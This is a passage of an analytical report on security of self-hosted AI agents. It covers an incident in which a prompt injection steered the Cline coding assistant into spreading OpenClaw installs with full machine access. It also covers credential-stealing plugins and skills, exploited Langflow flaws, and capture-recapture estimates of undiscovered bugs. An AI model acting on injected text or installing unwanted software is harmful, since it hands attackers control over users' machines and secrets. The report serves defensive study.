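In early 2026, an attacker installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, began with a prompt injection and ended with copies of OpenClaw that had full access to the machines. Hostile text first steered a model, and tampered software then carried the effects to people who had never seen that text. The attacker did not have to break into OpenClaw, because an unwanted agent with full access is dangerous even if its code has no flaws. Owners who do not know they have the program will also not update it or check its settings.

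Another attacker targeted people who had chosen to run OpenClaw. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes three malicious versions of a plugin that connects OpenClaw to MemOS, a memory system for AI agents. The security company Socket found that the account that published them had previously published genuine versions, but that the malicious ones had bypassed the project's usual build process. Socket therefore suspects that someone had taken over the account.

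The malware ran whenever the Gateway started and each time the plugin looked up memories for a user's prompt. It searched for credentials to GitHub, Amazon's cloud, Slack, Stripe and other services, and it exposed the user's prompts to the attacker. Socket examined the malware's code. The malicious releases are well documented, but SC Media does not report the number of victims, and there is little documentation of how much was stolen.

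This harmful add-on was a plugin rather than a skill, and OpenClaw's policy would not treat it as a vulnerability in the program. Staying on version 0.1.20, the last safe one, would have kept the malware out. Socket advises anyone who loaded a malicious version to treat the machine as compromised and replace every secret the malware could have reached, including any typed into a prompt.

Malware that isn't designed to target OpenClaw can also steal an agent's credentials. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reports that the program, then called Moltbot, kept keys and passwords in plain text, and that some remained in backup files after the owner had deleted them. This is evidence of a weakness rather than a theft, but password-stealing malware was already reaching OpenClaw users through skills. Malicious skills have continued to appear, and the security company Acronis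 had identified more than 575 by November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

### Attacks on Langflow in late 2026

Langflow again provides the clearest evidence of attacks on flaws in the code itself. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server read its files without logging in. One of those files holds the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens, so an attacker who read it might be able to forge a login. A ready-made test for the flaw became public on 13 July 2026. CrowdSec, which monitors attacks across the internet, saw the first attempt on 19 August and had recorded 275 addresses attempting the attack by the end of the month.

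CrowdSec counted attempts, so its figure does not show how many succeeded. One attacker can use many addresses, and some of the requests may have come from researchers. A server running version 1.7.1 or later would have refused the requests. Anyone who updated after an attack would also need to replace the signing key.

*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were using another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, to run Python code on Langflow servers without logging in. In October, *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) again reported attempts to exploit a critical flaw that lets attackers run code. In all these cases the flaw was in Langflow's code, but the attacks could work only where an operator had left a server unpatched and reachable by attackers.

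Attackers also still use old flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page that tracks one of the earliest Langflow flaws known to have been exploited, collects social media posts from November 2026 about an attacker who used the flaw against a decoy server run by VulnCheck. According to the posts, the attacker wanted keys for AI services, and Microsoft had linked the attacker's internet address to a campaign run with AI agents. The posts are weak evidence about who was behind the attack, but they show that someone was still trying the flaw about 19 months after its April 2025 CVE record, even though Langflow had fixed it in version 1.3.0.

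## How far the methods' findings overlap

Each method of assessing a self-hosted agent detects some kinds of failure and misses others. In the table, "directly" means the method normally produces confirmed cases of a failure, and "partly" means it produces suspected cases or catches only some cases.

| Method | Flaw in the code | Unsafe installation | Hostile text that steers the model | Harmful skill |
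|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly: names likely places | Partly: names risky settings | Partly: rates the danger | Partly: rates the danger |
| Code audit | Directly: engineers reproduce flaws | Missed: examines no installation | Partly: checks limits on a misled model | Missed: skills are outside the code |
| Automated scan | Partly: findings need confirming | Missed: does not see the operator's settings | Partly: covers code around the model | Partly: flags need confirming |
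| Configuration check | Missed: does not search the program's code | Directly: reads the actual settings | Partly: finds missing limits on tools | Partly: looks for unsafe patterns |
| Internet-wide scan | Partly: old versions suggest known flaws | Partly: sees exposure, rarely whether access is open | Missed: sends no instructions | Missed: cannot see skills |
| Penetration test | Directly: testers exploit flaws | Directly: attacks a running system | Directly: can use hidden instructions | Partly: only if in scope |
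| Red-teaming | Missed: tests usually exclude it | Missed: uses a clean machine | Directly: records what the agent does | Partly: tests planted skills only |
| Advisories | Directly: maintainers confirm flaws | Missed: operators' choices are out of scope | Partly: only if a control also fails | Missed: operators chose the skill |
| Issue reports and forums | Partly: often lack technical detail | Partly: some users describe their set-ups | Partly: many warnings, few cases | Partly: often second-hand |
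| Demonstrations and incidents | Directly: the attack works | Partly: covers single set-ups | Partly: isolated cases | Directly: analysts identify the malware |

Penetration tests have the broadest scope, but IBM's published tests covered two commercial products. Most of the evidence on OpenClaw therefore comes from narrower methods.

Several methods can find flaws in the code directly, and comparing their results could help estimate how many flaws every method missed. Comparing a code audit with a red-team exercise would not help, because their findings would overlap little even if both were complete.

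### Why shares and severities do not compare

Only 2.3 per cent of the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted concern the model's context. Injection accounts for 16.7 per cent of the labels that Akhond and colleagues gave to user reports. The second share is about seven times the first, but users do not necessarily encounter hostile text seven times as often as the advisories suggest.

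The maintainers' scope rules exclude prompt injection from the advisories unless it bypasses a control, but forum users can post about any prompt injection. The injection category in the user reports is also broader, and a user report can receive several labels, while each advisory is counted once. Any of these differences could change the shares even if attackers succeeded just as often.

Severity breakdowns are also hard to compare across methods. A scanner may rate a pattern in the code, an engineer rates a flaw after reproducing it, and a threat modeler rates a danger that may never have occurred. Each method also covers only some kinds of problems, so a larger share of critical findings may reflect which problems were rated rather than how secure the program is.

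### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish. If a quarter of a later catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

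For software, the flaws found by the first review are the marked fish. If two independent reviews find n1 and n2 flaws, and m of these are the same, the total is about:

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The added ones reduce the error in small samples and let the formula work when the reviews share no findings.

Suppose, in an invented example, that one review finds 20 flaws and another finds 30, with 5 in common. The second review has found a quarter of the first review's flaws. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 120. The corrected formula gives a slightly lower figure:

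(20 + 1)(30 + 1) / (5 + 1) − 1 = 107.5, or about 108

The reviewers know of 45 different flaws (20 + 30 − 5), so about 63 remain undiscovered.

That estimate is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 168 flaws, so the 45 already known could be nearly all of them. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single figures because intervals are more informative.

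The estimate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. In the example, it would fall to 92 if the reviewers matched one more pair of findings and rise to 129 if they matched one fewer. Trail of Bits recommends detecting duplicates by comparing the affected lines of code. However, two different mistakes can affect the same lines, and one mistake can appear in many places, as in the 13 OpenClaw advisories about changeable names.

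### Tests of the method's accuracy

Researchers have studied capture-recapture mainly in software inspections, where several people separately read a document and list its defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared the method's estimates of the total number of defects with known totals. It used requirements documents that professionals at a NASA centre had inspected in 1994 and 1995. One document, a 17-page description of a cash machine, contained 29 defects. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from each document's readers, then calculated the total that the overlap between each team's lists would have predicted.

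The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and even the best version for three inspectors had a median error above 27 per cent. The simple formula for two reviews is therefore the least reliable. With four or more inspectors, the best versions, which allow for some defects being easier to find than others, had a median error of 5 to 16 per cent.

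The estimates may have been even further below the true numbers than those figures show. The researchers knew of the defects in NASA's own documents only from later stages of development, which could also have missed some.

*A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) also found that too few inspectors can lead to substantial underestimates. Correcting new estimates by the size of past errors had theoretical limits, which the data confirmed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a correction that groups defects and adds a factor based on experience. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and still saw a need for practical experience with the method.

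A requirements document is also much easier to inspect than an agent's code. All the inspectors can read the same 17 pages in full, while two teams auditing OpenClaw may spend their time on different parts of its code.

### Hard flaws, shared tools and changing code

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and it can give too low a total when this is wrong. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 that neither review can find. If each review finds 40 of the easy ones, with 32 in common, the formula gives a total of about 50, half the true number. The reviewers, having found 48 flaws between them, would think they had found nearly everything.

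*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that flaws differ this much for AI systems. The researchers, who work for the security company AISLE, gave ten small or inexpensive models the code containing 95 known vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects. Each model searched four times. A separate model, which was not told which model had produced each finding, accepted a finding only if it matched the known flaw's location, cause, conditions and effect.

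In the version of the test that began with a security briefing on the code, each of the ten models found between 38 and 65 of the 95 flaws. All ten missed the same 11 flaws and found the same 21. If every flaw had been equally hard to find and the models had searched independently, each flaw would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being missed by all ten, so probably none would have been. The expected number found by all ten would have been less than one.

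This test was easier than a real search because the models were told which files to examine. It also includes only flaws that AISLE's AI system had already found, so it cannot show how many flaws such systems cannot find. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C code, while at least one model found each of the 24 JavaScript flaws. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, which is closely related to JavaScript, so AI reviewers may be less likely to all miss the same flaw there than in C code.

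Estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap also assumes that reviewers find flaws independently. Reviewers who use the same model or look for the same past mistakes will tend to find the same flaws, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. This could affect comparisons on OpenClaw, where Trail of Bits and the maintainers both used OpenAI's tools.

A small overlap is ambiguous too, because two systems' lists can differ partly by chance. When a model in *HoF-Bench* found a flaw, it usually did so in only some of its four searches. On average, a single search found 68 per cent of the flaws that the same model found in all four combined. Using different models still helped a little. One search by each of the four leading models would find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four searches by the best model.

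The third assumption is that the code does not change between reviews. By mid-February, OpenClaw's maintainers had patched the 15 flaws that AISLE reported, so an audit of a later version could not find them again. If someone compared those 15 with the 24 in Trail of Bits' audit and found no overlap, the formula would give a total of 399, which would be meaningless because the maintainers had fixed the 15 before that audit.

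More data on known flaws cannot fully solve these problems. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a paper on counting cases of disease, points out that people missed by every search cannot be observed. Wrong assumptions about how the searches are related can therefore bias the estimate. Estimates of how many flaws every reviewer has missed have the same problem.

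### How often people find the same flaw

Researchers were studying how often people independently find the same flaws long before AI systems searched code. Ozment (2005) describes a dispute about whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. One critic, Rescorla, argued that defenders were unlikely to find the same flaws as attackers, so fixing them would prevent few attacks. Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8 per cent of the vulnerabilities had more than one credited discoverer.

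*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate, with different parties independently reporting 12.7 per cent of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers because its data included duplicates created by Google's testing system and repeated reports by the same person.

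These rates probably underestimate how often two people could find the same flaw. Once developers have fixed and announced a flaw, other researchers have little reason to report it. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

AI tools seem to have made duplicate reports much more common. Willy Tarreau, who works on security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said the list now received duplicate reports from different people every day, which had "never happened before". Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, complaining in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to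 different people finding the same things with the same tools". The kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, adds that several researchers often find such a bug on the same day.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl's maintainers now also receive very detailed duplicate reports, which he takes as a sign that the reporters used AI. Neither he nor the kernel developers give a duplicate rate. The 4.4 per cent rate reported for Anthropic's Project Glasswing covers one programme's findings across many projects, so it does not show how often unrelated researchers find the same flaw in a single project.

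The rate of duplicate findings may become harder to measure. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, describes one bug bounty platform that warns researchers about a duplicate before they submit it, and another that closes clear duplicates automatically. This saves maintainers work, but independent discoveries may go unrecorded unless the platforms count them.

As duplicate reports become more common, an undisclosed flaw is also likely to stay secret for less time. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Tarreau argues that withholding details of a flaw is pointless if someone else can find and publish it the next day with a widely available tool. Attackers can use those tools too, so maintainers have a stronger reason to release fixes quickly.

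The only figure on overlap for OpenClaw comes from Fort, who counted 75 credits on the project's first 73 advisories because some named more than one independent reporter. At most two advisories, or about 3 per cent, therefore had a second credited finder. The number of duplicate reports was probably higher, since OpenClaw's *Security Triage*, a guide for the project's maintainers, lists duplication as a reason to close a report.

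### Several searches of curl

The best-documented case of many AI systems searching the same program is curl. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Anthropic's model Mythos then searched the code. Of its five findings, one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

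This small result could mean that the earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos could find, or that Mythos searched badly. The maintainers had fixed the problems those tools found, so nobody can tell how many of them Mythos would have found in the old code.

Other people were still finding flaws in curl. Shortly afterwards, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on it and reported 22 issues, and the maintainers had accepted one as a vulnerability by 12 June. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported a total of 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. AISLE (2026) claims to have found six of that release's 18 published vulnerabilities and attributes three to the next most successful AI organisation.

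By 24 August, Stenberg was reporting that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells the system that found them, so it has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the six published vulnerabilities show that two leading tools can both stop finding flaws while some remain.

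The curl searches were run at different times on changing code, and their published results include no flaw-by-flaw comparison. *HoF-Bench* makes one, but between models doing the same task. A non-exhaustive search for a flaw-by-flaw comparison of two methods on a self-hosted agent found none.

OpenClaw's maintainers could measure the overlap by choosing a single commit and asking several teams to examine it separately with different tools. Each team would report every flaw it confirmed, including those others had found, and an independent reviewer would match the flaws that have the same cause. The inspection research suggests using at least four teams. The maintainers could keep fixing the current version, since the teams would be working on a frozen copy.
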